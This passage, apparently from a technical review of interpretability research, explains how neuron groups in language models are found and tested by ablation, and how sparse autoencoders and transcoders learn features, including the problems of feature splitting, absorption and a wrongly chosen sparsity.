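The method keeps links with a z-score of at least 8. If neuron A appears on 20,000 of ten million prompts and neuron B on 10,000, they would be expected to share 20 prompts by chance, with a standard deviation of about 4.5. If they share 60, the z-score is about 8.9 and the method keeps the link. If neuron C appears on a million prompts and neuron D on 500,000, the expected count is 50,000 and the standard deviation is about 223. If they share 51,000, the z-score is only about 4.5 and the method drops the link, even though C and D share 850 times as many prompts as A and B.

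The z-score is unreliable for very rare neurons. Two neurons that each appear on 100 prompts have an expected count of 0.001, so a single shared prompt gives a z-score of about 32. The method also requires at least five shared prompts, which excludes such pairs.

Two neurons can also be strongly linked only because both matter for the same kind of text. Suppose two neurons each appear on 20,000 prompts, all in the mathematical quarter of the collection, and have nothing else in common. They would share about 160 prompts, while the null model predicts 40 for the whole collection, which gives a z-score of about 19. For neurons ten times as common, the z-score would be about 190. The method therefore needs further tests to distinguish neurons that share a function from neurons that both matter for mathematics.

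### Finding groups at several scales

The Leiden algorithm then divides the graph into groups. It moves neurons between groups whenever a move improves a total score, checks that each group is connected internally, then treats each group as a single node and repeats. It is a successor to the Louvain algorithm, which can produce groups whose parts aren't connected to each other.

The score Shilov and colleagues use is the Constant Potts Model. With z-scores as link weights, a group of n neurons contributes

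(sum of the link weights inside the group) − γ × n(n − 1)/2.

The second term subtracts a fixed amount γ, the resolution, for every pair of neurons in the group. Suppose three neurons have links of 300, 280 and 40. With γ = 128, the trio scores 620 − 384 = 236 and the strongest pair alone scores 172, so the algorithm keeps all three. With γ = 256, the trio scores −148 and the strongest pair scores 44, so the algorithm keeps only the pair. A higher resolution therefore gives smaller, tighter groups.

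No single resolution suits every behaviour, so the researchers ran the algorithm at γ = 32, 64, 128, 256, 512 and 1,024 and pooled the results. They removed 17 "always-on" neurons, which are in the top five on more than a fifth of prompts, and discarded groups of more than 128 neurons. They also left out the last two of the model's 32 layers, where influence seemed to spread over more neurons even on individual prompts.

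### Three ablation tests

Shilov and colleagues tested these candidate groups on about ten million new prompts, trying each group only on prompts where at least one of its neurons was in the top five. They chose some of the layers that contain the group's neurons and made three different changes there at the last position.

| Test | Neurons set to zero in the chosen layers | KL divergence required to pass |
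|---|---|---|
| Necessity | The group | At least 0.7 |
| Sufficiency | All except the group and the always-on neurons | At most 0.2 |
| Layer necessity | All except the always-on neurons | At least 0.7 |

If a model is certain of the next token, the KL divergence (with natural logarithms) reaches the 0.7 threshold when that token's probability falls to about 0.5, and the 0.2 threshold when it falls to about 0.82.

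If the chosen layers contribute nothing to a prediction, any group of neurons in them will look sufficient, because an experimenter can remove almost everything in those layers without harming the prediction. Layer necessity excludes this case. The necessity test checks whether the other neurons in those layers can make up for the loss of the group.

A group must pass all three tests on the same layers, but the researchers try several sets of layers. If a group's neurons lie in layers 2, 5, 8, 12, 13 and 14, they test every run of neighbouring entries in that list, such as 5, 8 and 12. This gives 21 attempts per prompt, and a group spread over more layers gets more. Some groups will pass by chance, so the results need a comparison with random groups that have the same number of attempts.

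### The neurons for "an"

The group that promotes words beginning with a vowel after "an" passed all three tests on 20,339 prompts, 99.7% of which ended in "an". To see how often the group matters after "an", Shilov and colleagues sampled 8,000 prompts ending in that word, whether or not the group had passed the tests on them. They then intervened in the six layers that contain the group's six neurons. These layers have 86,016 MLP neurons in total.

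| Change in the six layers | Median KL divergence | Average change in the top token's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the six neurons | 4.99 | 0.42 |
| Keep only the four always-on neurons | 3.15 | 0.38 |
| Keep only the six neurons and the four always-on neurons | 0.053 | 0.08 |

The top token's average probability was 0.57 before any change, so removing the six neurons eliminated most of it. Removing six random neurons had almost no effect on most prompts.

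Oddly, removing only the six neurons does more damage than removing them along with nearly everything else in their layers. This may be because the other neurons favour words that fit the meaning but start with a consonant. For example, after "Diagnostic services play an", the intact model's top prediction is "essential", with a probability of 0.75. Without the six neurons, the top prediction is "crucial", which fits the meaning but not the article "an".

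Removing the group changed almost nothing on a small share of the prompts. These included fixed expressions such as "to give you an", where "example" is presumably so predictable that the rest of the model produces it without the group.

The group still works when any one neuron is removed because the others can largely make up for it. In the tests of every combination on 100 prompts, the neuron in layer 14 alone reduced the average KL divergence from 4.56 to 0.68, and adding the neuron in layer 5 reduced it to 0.07. Without the layer 14 neuron, the neurons in layers 5 and 12 still reduced it to about 0.2. Starting from the full group, removing the neurons in layers 14 and 5 raised the divergence to 0.65, and also removing the one in layer 12 raised it to 2.20. Shilov and colleagues call this redundant voting, in which the neurons make unequal contributions that can partly replace each other.

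Another group, of seven neurons, helps the model copy names from earlier in the text, such as "Delta" from a mention of the file Delta.exe. This group depends on one neuron in layer 23, whose removal raises the average KL divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. Both groups pass the same three tests, so passing them doesn't show whether a group's members are near-substitutes or one of them is crucial.

### What "explained" means

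Shilov and colleagues call a prompt explained if some group passes the three tests on at least one layer. They explained 10.3% of the new prompts this way. The figure fell to 8.7% when they required one group to pass on at least four layers together, and to 3.3% for twelve layers. On 6.7% of the prompts, a group of at most 16 neurons passed on at least one layer.

Pooling the resolutions made a large difference, since the best single one reached only 5.7%. But adding eight more brought the total only to 10.4%, so there is little to gain from trying others. Coverage was nearly the same on the prompts that produced the groups, which suggests that the groups aren't specific to those prompts.

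"Explained" overstates what these tests show. When a group passes on one layer, the other 31 layers still have all their neurons, and attention and the processing of every earlier position in the text work normally. A pass shows that a few neurons account for most of what that layer's MLP contributes to the next token. It doesn't show how the model recognised the situation or what the other layers added. The 10.3% figure is a share of prompts, so it doesn't measure how much of the model's computation runs through small groups.

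The definition can also exclude prompts that do depend on small groups of neurons. A prompt counts only if removing some set of layers substantially changes the prediction. If the prediction is so well supported that none of the tested removals does this, it remains unexplained, even if only a few neurons are at work in each layer.

### Which behaviours the groups support

To find out what the groups do, the researchers had a language model sort 5,281 groups into a list of categories, using examples of predictions with and without each group. These groups were all found at γ = 256, and each had at least ten explained prompts.

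| Behaviour | Share of groups | Share of the prompts they explain |
|---|---|---|
| Common phrases | 42% | 31% |
| Suppressing a token | 20% | 20% |
| Formatting | 9% | 19% |
| Grammar | 3% | 15% |
| Completing part of a word | 8% | 6% |
| Vocabulary of a topic | 9% | 3% |
| Retrieval and computation | 4% | 3% |
| Other | 5% | 3% |

Shilov and colleagues warn that the labels may be wrong or too broad, so the proportions are approximate, but the differences between the two columns are still informative. There are few grammar groups, but each applies to many prompts because articles and plurals are so common. A topic group, such as one for football vocabulary, applies to far fewer prompts.

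Many of the groups represent something about the output that would rarely appear on a list of concepts. One promotes "each" only when it begins the phrase "each other". Another suppresses the word "fraction". After "we could conceivably give", the model assigns "fractions" a probability of 0.21, which rises to 0.74 without this group. Someone looking only at the texts that activate these neurons might struggle to guess what they do.

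Other groups are closer to a general skill. A multiplication group of 42 neurons in layers 18 to 21 is involved in explicit sums, factorising numbers and converting kilometres to miles. But this kind of behaviour is rare in the results. Since all the groups at this resolution together explain 5.7% of prompts, retrieval and computation account for at most about one prompt in 600.

The small share for retrieval fits with Shone and Dunlap's finding that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although the neurons involved generally represent concepts related to the fact. If recall of a fact is spread this widely, a search for small groups will tend to miss it.

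### Testing co-activation directly

In a separate experiment with one million prompts, Shilov and colleagues changed only the score that selects the top five neurons. Some versions ranked neurons by activation alone, which groups them by a form of co-activation. The figures below are for the 10,000 groups that added the most coverage in each run, on about 850,000 test prompts.

| Score that selects the neurons | Prompts explained |
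|---|---|
| Activation × gradient | 9.94% |
| Standardised activation × gradient | 9.04% |
| Gradient alone | 6.31% |
| Activation × size of the neuron's output weights | 2.74% |
| Activation alone | 2.72% |
| Standardised activation alone | 2.53% |
| Shuffled groups | 2.91% |

Standardised activation measures how unusual an activation is for that neuron, which prevents neurons with large typical values from filling every list, but it didn't help. The gradient alone did more than twice as well as any score that didn't use the gradient. The choice of prediction mattered less. Using the gradient for the token that came next in the text, instead of the model's top prediction, still gave 8.88%.

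So in this model, finding the neurons that are most active on the same prompts is a poor way to find the ones that jointly determine the next token. The shuffled groups scored slightly higher, but this doesn't show that co-activation does worse than chance, because the shuffled groups had an advantage. The researchers made them by taking the groups from the activation × gradient run that had explained at least one prompt and swapping neurons between those groups within each layer. The better method had therefore already identified every neuron in a shuffled group as influential. A single influential neuron may sometimes be enough for a group to pass, whatever the others do.

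A fairer baseline for co-activation would shuffle the groups that the activation-only runs produced. If the original groups did better than the shuffled ones, co-activation would contain some information about which neurons work together, even though activation is a poor way to choose the neurons.

The experiment also tests only one form of co-activation. It ranks the neurons on each prompt, whereas NeuroCartography ranks the inputs for each neuron, which lets a neuron with modest activations join a group if it is selective. All three tests measure the effect on the next token. A group that represents a text's subject could be useful to the model without changing the next-token prediction much. It might affect later tokens instead, because attention lets later positions use information from earlier ones. Co-activation could still be a good way to find neurons that represent the same property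 of the input, which is what Park and colleagues used it for with images.

### Functional networks

Several other studies group the parts of language models by their activity and test the groups in different ways. *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) uses independent component analysis (ICA), a technique neuroscientists use to separate a brain scan into networks of regions that are active together.

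ICA treats the recorded signals X as a mixture of hidden sources S:

X = A × S.

The algorithm has to find both A and S. It first transforms the signals to make them uncorrelated with equal variance. It then looks for combinations whose values are least bell-shaped, because mixing independent signals tends to make them more bell-shaped. The entries of A describe how strongly each neuron takes part in each source, and the neurons whose entries for a source are above a threshold form a functional network. Unlike the Leiden algorithm, ICA can put one neuron in several networks.

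The "neurons" in this study are the outputs of an MLP block. Each output is a sum over thousands of hidden neurons, so the study's networks aren't directly comparable with the groups for "an" or "each other".

Liu and colleagues did test whether removing their networks changes a model's predictions. They tuned GPT-2, an older language model with 9,216 of these outputs, to classify news articles, then set the outputs in one network at a time to zero. Removing a network of 36 outputs reduced accuracy from 86% to 57%, and removing one of 21 reduced it to 66%, but removing one of 72 reduced it only to 85%. On a test of whether film reviews are positive, removing all ten networks reduced accuracy from 92% to 54%, close to guessing, while removing a random 15% of the outputs reduced it only to 91%.

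This shows that some networks contain outputs the model depends on, but not that ICA has found the outputs that work together. Random outputs are a weak comparison because ICA favours outputs with strong, distinctive activity, and some of these could be important individually. A better control would remove the same number of equally active outputs from outside the networks.

The results for a larger model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, raise another doubt. Removing ten networks cut its accuracy on film reviews from 84% to zero. A model that had lost only its understanding of reviews would guess and be right about half the time. The score of zero suggests that the model stopped giving usable answers, and Liu and colleagues say that the removal severely compromised its ability to produce coherent text. The networks seem to contain something the model needs for every task, so this test can't connect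 them to particular concepts.

The researchers also kept the networks and removed everything else. Performance recovered as they extracted more networks, and in GPT-2 a set of 830 outputs was enough for 85% accuracy on news. But accuracy can be misleading here. On CoLA, a test of whether sentences are grammatical, Qwen2.5 and ChatGLM3-6B both scored exactly 0.6913 with each of four different sets of outputs. These identical scores suggest that both models were giving one fixed answer to every question.

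The networks were also less stable in larger models. Liu and colleagues made ten template networks from one set of texts and looked for matches in networks from individual texts, counting an overlap above 0.2 as a match. Two networks of 30 outputs each have an overlap of exactly 0.2 if they share 10 outputs. GPT-2 had up to 208 matches for one template on one kind of text, but ChatGLM3-6B had only 19 across all ten templates and four kinds of text. The researchers suspect that larger models divide their functions more finely, and that ten components are too few to capture this.

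*Pruning Large Language Models by Identifying and Preserving Functional Networks* (2025) uses functional networks to decide which parts of a model to keep when shrinking it, and *FNF* (2026) compares them between models to tell whether two models belong to the same family. A functional network can help identify a model's family without corresponding to any concept, as long as it is similar in related models and different in others.

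### Modules for topics and skills

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, group neurons and texts at the same time. They record each neuron's average activity over each text, then divide all the neurons and texts into K modules. They aim for each module's neurons to be especially active on that module's texts.

The algorithm groups neurons and texts into modules to maximise the average activation inside the modules multiplied by a balance score, the harmonic mean of the module sizes. A module's size is its number of neurons times its number of texts. Two modules of size 1,000 have a balance score of 1,000, but if the sizes are 1,990 and 10, the score is about 20. The algorithm moves one neuron at a time to whichever module gives the highest product, then does the same for the texts, and repeats until nothing moves.

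Yu and colleagues applied this to three sizes of Qwen2.5 model. Dividing the 3-billion-parameter model into ten modules produced recognisable subjects such as programming and writing. With twenty modules, the writing module split into creative, formal and professional writing. They also trained a simple classifier to predict a text's category from the modules' average activations. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the classifier was 75% accurate with ten modules, against 71% for modules from K-means, a standard clustering method. With twenty modules, the figures were 82% and 79%.

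Like a probe, this shows that the modules contain information about the category. The main experiments don't remove any modules, so they don't show whether the model uses them. The separation between modules is also partly a result of the method, which places every neuron and every text in exactly one module and penalises unequal sizes. It would return separate modules of similar size even if the model's functions overlapped heavily. Averaging over a text also hides brief activity. A neuron that is active only after "an" would have a similar average in most English texts, so this approach can find neurons for a topic but would probably miss those for an article such as "an".

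In *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025) group much larger units, or modules, which are whole weight matrices in models from the Llama 2 family. They also start from a list of skills, so they aren't looking for concepts nobody has named. They use ChatGPT 3.5 to list the skills needed for questions from 174 multiple-choice datasets, and a pruning program to identify the weights that matter for each dataset. They link two modules if both matter for datasets that need the same skills, then find groups with the Louvain algorithm.

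Bhandari and colleagues intervened by further training either the group of modules associated with certain skills, a random set of the same size, or the whole model. Training the associated group changed the weights most, but gave no clear advantage in accuracy over training the random set, and training the whole model worked best. They conclude that skills in these models are spread widely. That is plausible, but the experiment mainly tests where a model can learn something new, which may differ from the modules it uses for skills it already has. Ablating the associated group and the random set would test more directly which modules the model already uses.

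### What the search can miss

Of these studies, only the one by Shilov and colleagues tested each prompt both by removing the groups and by keeping them while removing the rest of the same layers, with shuffled groups for comparison. Their method still misses some things, which affects how to interpret its coverage.

The method examines only the last position in the prompt. When a model completes "2+5=", some neurons might process the two numbers where they appear, while others combine them at the end. The method can find only the latter. It would also miss the earlier stages of any behaviour in which the model computes something mid-sentence and uses it several words later.

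At each resolution, the Leiden algorithm puts every neuron in just one group. If a neuron helps with both grammar and formatting, the algorithm can group it with the grammar neurons or the formatting neurons, but not both. Pooling six resolutions allows some overlap, because the neuron may have different partners at different resolutions, but nothing ensures that these partners correspond to its different functions.

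The choice of prompts also affects the groups. If a behaviour is rare in the prompts, its neurons may share too few of them to be linked. Shilov and colleagues added about half a million prompts aimed at behaviours they already expected to depend on few neurons, including grammar in other languages, code and quiz questions, so the search is a little less open-ended than it appears.

Using more of the same text may not raise coverage much, since it was 9.9% with one million prompts and 10.3% with ten million, although the two runs used somewhat different test prompts. Different kinds of text, or an algorithm that allows groups to overlap, might reveal more. Shilov and colleagues say that 10.3% isn't an upper limit on how much of the model's behaviour small groups of neurons can account for.

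## Learning a sparse dictionary of features

Grouping can only assign whole neurons, so if a neuron responds to two concepts, any group that includes it will mix both. Dictionary learning instead looks for a set of directions in a layer's activation space, called a dictionary. Each direction is a feature, and the aim is to rebuild any of the layer's activations as a weighted sum of only a few features.

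### From a few factors to millions of features

*Deep Feature Factorization For Concept Discovery* (Collins, Achanta and Süsstrunk, 2018) applied an early version of this idea to image models. It used non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) to split activations into additive factors, each a direction in activation space. It factorised the activations at every position in each picture, so it could show a factor's strength as a heat map over the pictures. NMF suits layers that end in a ReLU because their activations are never negative. Saini and Papalexakis later extended the method to include pixels.

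The researcher chooses the number of factors in advance. For photographs of a gymnast, one factor covered most of her body. Two factors separated her midsection from her limbs, three also distinguished her arms from her legs, and a fourth covered the beam. Some image sets contained as few as five pictures.

This works for finding the parts that a few pictures share, but a language model probably uses far more concepts than one of its layers has neurons. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can learn more features than the layer has neurons, and they let only a few features be active on each input.

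The second condition is necessary because there are more features than neurons. In the earlier example, three concepts share two neurons, with directions 120 degrees apart. These directions add up to zero, so strengths of (1, 0, 0) and (3, 2, 2) produce the same activation. With more directions than neurons, there are always infinitely many such alternatives. Choosing the solution with the fewest active features gives (1, 0, 0).

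*Position* (2025) describes work from 2011 and 2014 that trained SAEs directly on images and found features such as edges. In 2023, researchers applied SAEs to language models. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) stresses that the method needs only unlabelled activations and far less computing power than training the model. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues studied a one-layer model with 512 neurons, using dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features.

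It was unclear whether dictionary learning would work for large models. In 2024, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues trained a dictionary of 34 million features on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet (*Scaling Monosemanticity*), and Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues trained one of 16 million features on OpenAI's GPT-4 (*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*).

### Training the autoencoder

The researcher first chooses a layer and a large, varied collection of text, then runs the network on the text and records the layer's activation at each token. Bricken and colleagues used 8 billion activations. The SAE learns an encoder and a decoder from these activations while the network's own weights stay fixed.

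For an activation x, the encoder computes a list f with the strength of every feature:

f = ReLU(W(x − b) + c).

Here W is a new table of weights with one row per feature, and b is a list of learned numbers that the encoder subtracts from every activation. The list c can give each feature a threshold. For example, a feature whose entry in c is −0.3 has zero strength unless its reading is above 0.3.

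The decoder then rebuilds the activation from the m features:

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_m d_m,

where d_i is the direction of feature i, with length 1. Training adjusts all these numbers to reduce the loss

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_m).

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, grows with the total strength of the active features. A larger λ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction. The directions need a fixed length because training could otherwise reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions.

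More powerful algorithms search for the best combination of features separately on each input. Bricken and colleagues preferred a simple encoder partly because it can handle billions of activations. They also worried that a stronger algorithm might extract features that the network can't access. The simple encoder is similar to one of the network's own MLP layers, so it should be about as good at separating overlapping features.

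During training, many features often go dead, meaning they stop activating on any input. In the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet, about 65% of the features were inactive over a sample of 10 million tokens, leaving roughly 12 million in use. Bricken and colleagues periodically reset dead features to match activations that the SAE was rebuilding badly. Gao and colleagues started the encoder's weights as a copy of the decoder's directions and added a loss term that trains dead features to rebuild whatever the active ones miss. Only 7% of their 16 million features were dead.

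### A reconstruction by hand

Suppose an SAE has learned the three directions from the example above, (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Assume also that the encoder weights for each feature point along that feature's direction, and that b and c are zero.

If the first concept is present at strength 2 and the second at strength 1, the activation is 2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (−0.5, 0.87) = (1.5, 0.87). The three readings are 1.5, 0 and −1.5, and the ReLU sets the negative one to zero. The decoder returns 1.5 × (1, 0) = (1.5, 0), so the squared error is 0.87², or about 0.75.

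The table adds three inputs with one concept each.

| Concepts present | Activation | Feature strengths | Reconstruction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, at 2 | (2, 0) | 2, 0, 0 | (2, 0) | 0 |
| Second, at 2 | (−1, 1.73) | 0, 2, 0 | (−1, 1.73) | 0 |
| Third, at 2 | (−1, −1.73) | 0, 0, 2 | (−1, −1.73) | 0 |
| First at 2, second at 1 | (1.5, 0.87) | 1.5, 0, 0 | (1.5, 0) | 0.75 |

L0 is the average number of active features, which is 1 here. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is the total squared error divided by the total squared error from always guessing the average activation. The average is about (0.38, 0.22), and the squared distances of the four activations from it add up to 14.25. The FVU is therefore 0.75/14.25, or about 0.05.

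This SAE captures all but 5% of the variation, but it misses one of the five occurrences of a concept. Its directions are correct, since strengths of 2 and 1 would rebuild the fourth activation exactly. The encoder doesn't find these strengths because interference from the first concept cancels the reading for the second. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, treats such encoder errors as a separate problem from learning the wrong dictionary.

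### Labelling the features

To find out what a feature represents, researchers run the network and the SAE on more text and look at the passages where the feature is most active. Templeton and colleagues used the top 20 inputs for each feature. One feature's strongest examples were nearly all about the Golden Gate Bridge, but it was also active, more weakly, on similar bridges and other monuments. To check their labels, Templeton and colleagues had another model, Claude 3 Opus, score how well the text matched the label for about 1,000 activations of each of four features.

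Labels can easily be too broad. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The explanation "stop" scored highly on an automated test because it covers every case in which the feature is active, even though it also covers many in which the feature is inactive. A fair test should include those inactive cases too.

Looking at which tokens a feature promotes also helps, as it does with neuron groups. Bricken and colleagues found a feature that is most active on "the" in mathematical prose and makes words such as "denominator" more likely to come next.

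### Width, sparsity and layer

The compute needed for training grows with the number of features times the number of training steps. The experiments in *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets* (Balagansky, Aksenov and colleagues, 2025), which used 65,536 features on Google's small open model Gemma-2-2B, took about 20 days of processing on a high-end graphics processor. For larger models, Gao and colleagues needed more features to reach the same error at the same sparsity.

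Wider dictionaries have room for rarer concepts and usually reconstruct activations with less error. But the error can't determine the right width. As Gao and colleagues point out, a dictionary wide enough to give every activation its own direction would reconstruct each one perfectly with a single active feature and reveal nothing about the network.

*CE-Bench* (Gulko, Peng and Kumar, 2025) compared feature activations on pairs of contrasting stories about the same subject. Interpretability scores rose as dictionaries grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 features. Some of this improvement may be because the score depends on the single most responsive feature, and a larger dictionary is more likely to contain a highly responsive one.

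The L1 penalty makes the SAE underestimate feature strengths, a side effect called shrinkage. Suppose a feature's true strength is s, the SAE's estimate is f, and no other feature is active. Minimising (s − f)² + λf then gives f = s − λ/2. With s = 2 and λ = 0.4, the estimate is 1.8 instead of 2. Other SAE variants limit the number of active features in different ways.

| Variant | How it selects active features | How the researcher sets L0 |
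|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Keeps every positive score, with an L1 penalty | Indirectly, through λ |
| Gated | Decides whether a feature is active separately from how strong it is | Indirectly, through a penalty |
| JumpReLU | Learns a threshold for each feature | Indirectly, through a penalty |
| TopK | Keeps the k highest scores on each input | Directly; the same for every input |
| BatchTopK | Keeps the highest scores in a batch of inputs, k per input on average | Directly; varies between inputs |

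TopK needs no penalty, so it avoids shrinkage. But whether a feature is active then depends on the other features' scores, as Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) discuss in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*. With k = 2, a feature that scores 3 is active if the other scores are 4 and 1, but inactive if they are 4 and 5. A passage can therefore contain a feature's concept without appearing among that feature's examples.

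The researcher also has to decide which activations to decompose. Bricken and colleagues used the MLP neurons, which makes it easy to compare features with neurons. Templeton and colleagues used the residual stream, the running sum of the outputs of every attention and MLP block. The residual stream has fewer entries than the MLP's hidden layer, so training takes less compute, and using it may help with features that the model spreads over several layers. Templeton and colleagues chose the middle of the model because they expected to find abstract concepts there. Gao and colleagues used activations from five-sixths of the way through GPT-4.

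The residual stream contains information from all the earlier layers, so finding a feature there doesn't show which block computed it. Gulko and colleagues found similar interpretability scores for attention, MLP and residual activations in one layer of Gemma-2-2B. The choice of which activations to train the dictionary on can therefore depend mostly on whether researchers want to know what the model represents at some point in the network or what a particular block contributes.

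### Transcoders

An SAE trained on an MLP block's output describes what the block produced, but not how the block computed it. A transcoder is also a sparse dictionary, but it receives the block's input and predicts the output. Its loss, as *Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2025) gives it, is

‖MLP(x) − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_m).

The only change is that the target is MLP(x) instead of x. Each feature has an encoder direction, which determines what activates it, and a decoder direction, which determines what it adds to the output.

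*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) illustrates the advantage with surnames. Suppose a researcher trains one SAE before an MLP block and another after it, and finds that a feature for Polish surnames helps activate a later feature on one input. The influence passes through many neurons whose responses also depend on the rest of the input, so on other text the Polish surname feature might be active without activating the later one.

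*DifFRACT* (2026) explains that with transcoders, the connection between two features along a path through MLP blocks alone is the same for every prompt. Its strength is the inner product of the earlier feature's decoder direction and the later feature's encoder direction. If these are (0.6, 0.8) and (1, 0.5), the product is 0.6 + 0.4 = 1, so each unit of the earlier feature's activation adds 1 to the later feature's score. Connections through attention still depend on the prompt.

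However, a transcoder replaces the original block, so its features may not correspond to steps the network takes, even when its error is small. The proposed connections need testing in the original network.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses a separate transcoder with 163,840 features for each layer of Qwen-3 models. Cross-layer transcoders instead predict a contribution to the outputs of all later MLP blocks, so a single feature can represent something the model computes over several layers.

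### Feature splitting and absorption

Feature splitting means that one feature becomes several as the dictionary grows. Bricken and colleagues saw this with base64, a code that represents data as strings of letters and digits. Their 512-feature dictionary had one feature for base64, their 4,096-feature dictionary had three, and their 16,384-feature dictionary had many more. Of the three features in the 4,096-feature dictionary, one responded mainly to letters and another mainly to digits. The third responded to strings that encode readable text, a distinction the researchers hadn't thought to look for.

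Splitting can therefore be useful, but it can also remove the feature for the general concept. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima et al., 2025) gives the example of a punctuation feature that splits into features for commas, periods and question marks. After the split, no single feature represents punctuation in general, even if the network uses that concept.

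Feature absorption is harder to notice. A general feature stays in the dictionary but does not activate on some inputs where a more specific feature does. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) examined a feature in a published SAE for Gemma-2-2B that is active on most words beginning with S. It was inactive on "short", and a feature for that word was active instead, although the model could name the word's first letter.

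This lowers the sparsity penalty. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" have perpendicular directions of length 1, and both are present at strength 1. Two separate features have a total strength of 2, while a single feature pointing halfway between the two directions rebuilds the same activation with a strength of 1.41. The SAE can therefore reduce its loss by adding "starts with S" to the "short" feature and leaving the general feature inactive on that word.

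Chanin and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data in which a general concept was present on 25% of inputs and a specific one on 5%. The SAE learned both correctly when they occurred independently. But when the specific concept appeared only together with the general one, the general feature did not activate on inputs containing both. This reduced the average number of active features per input for the two concepts from 0.30 to 0.25, with no loss in reconstruction.

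They also tested whether Gemma uses the absorbed information. Removing the "short" feature had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter. If they first took the "starts with S" part out of the feature's direction, removing what remained had no significant effect. A concept can therefore be present even when its feature is inactive, which matters for anyone using features as detectors. Absorption was more common in wider and sparser dictionaries.

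An SAE can also merge two concepts when neither is a more specific case of the other. Bussmann and colleagues give the example of "red" and "triangle", which an SAE may combine into a feature for red triangles, so that one feature is active instead of two.

Zhang and colleagues give geometric reasons why adding features doesn't always help. A ReLU feature is active on one side of a flat boundary in activation space, so the region where several features are all active is convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points. If activations for other things lie between a concept's examples, any set of features that are all active on every example will also all be active on those other things. This can make it impossible to separate a specific concept from the rest of a more general one.

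### When the sparsity is wrong

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that L0 has a correct value, and that using an incorrect one produces features that mix concepts. Researchers often treat the choice as a matter of convenience, since a lower L0 gives simpler descriptions and a higher one gives better reconstructions.

For example, suppose concepts A and B have directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), each with strength 1 when present. A appears alone on 50% of inputs, B alone on 10%, and both together on 40%, so the true L0 is 1.4. If the SAE can use only one feature at a time, the correct dictionary misses a concept whenever both are present, and its average squared error is 0.4. Replacing B's direction with the mixture (0.71, 0.71) reconstructs the joint cases exactly but causes an error of 0.5 when B is alone. The average error falls to 0.05, so reducing the error leads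 to the wrong dictionary.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found the same effect with 50 artificial concepts, of which 11 were present on average. The SAE learned all 50 when L0 was set to 11. When L0 was set to 5, every feature was affected, yet the SAE's error was 2.73, lower than the 4.88 for the true directions at the same L0. Comparing SAEs by their error at equal L0 can therefore favour the worse dictionary. Concepts that rarely appear together also distort features. For example, a feature for French poetry might acquire a negative amount of "Harry Potter".

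An L0 of 18 also produced mixed features, though many others were still correct. Setting L0 too high can do more damage than this. Lamsiyah and colleagues report that in a synthetic test with 128 known features, a TopK SAE recovered 98.4% of them with k = 20 but only 23.4% with k = 50.

In a real model nobody knows the true L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest training SAEs at several L0 values and measuring how similar the features' directions are, since mixing makes them more alike. In Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, the similarity rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200. Probes that used only a few features also worked best near 200. Many published SAEs have an L0 below 100. In one layer the similarity was almost flat over a wide range of L0, so this measure is better for ruling out values that are too low than for finding the best one.

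But one L0 may not suit every concept. For features that detect a word's first letter, Chanin and colleagues got the cleanest results at an L0 between 25 and 100, depending on the layer. JumpReLU can adapt to differences between concepts because each feature has its own threshold, and it did better than BatchTopK when L0 was high. Starting with a high L0 seems safer if the right value is uncertain. In the artificial data, lowering L0 to the correct value during training still produced the right features, but raising it from too low a value left many of them wrong.

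### Nested dictionaries

Matryoshka SAEs, which Bussmann and colleagues named after Russian nesting dolls, try to keep general and specific features in the same dictionary. They order the features and add up the reconstruction errors for several dictionary sizes:

Σ_m ‖x − x̂_m‖²,

where x̂_m uses only the first m features. For Gemma-2-2B, the sizes were 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536.

Suppose feature 500 represents female names and feature 20,000 represents "Lily". If feature 500 is not active on "Lily", the three smallest dictionaries cannot represent the name, and their errors rise. Training therefore favors keeping feature 500 active on "Lily". In a small model trained on children's stories, an ordinary dictionary of 300 features had a feature for female words that was active on "Lily". In a dictionary of 1,000, the corresponding feature was not active on that name. A Matryoshka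 SAE with 25,000 features had both a general feature that was active on "Lily" and a specific feature for the name.

On Gemma-2-2B, with an L0 of 40, the absorption rate for first letters was 0.05 for the Matryoshka SAE and 0.49 for BatchTopK. The Matryoshka SAE needed one feature per letter on average, while BatchTopK needed three. But the Matryoshka SAE explained 70% of the variance, compared with 72% for BatchTopK, and took about 50% longer to train. This seems a good trade for finding concepts. However, an L0 of 40 is well below the 200 or so that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend for the same model, so some of BatchTopK's absorption may be due to the low L0.

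*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that nesting doesn't fully solve these problems. One likely reason is that nesting protects a general feature from a more specific one only if at least one of the smaller dictionaries contains the general feature but not the specific one. If the features for female names and "Lily" are both among the first 2,048, nesting adds no pressure to keep the general feature active.

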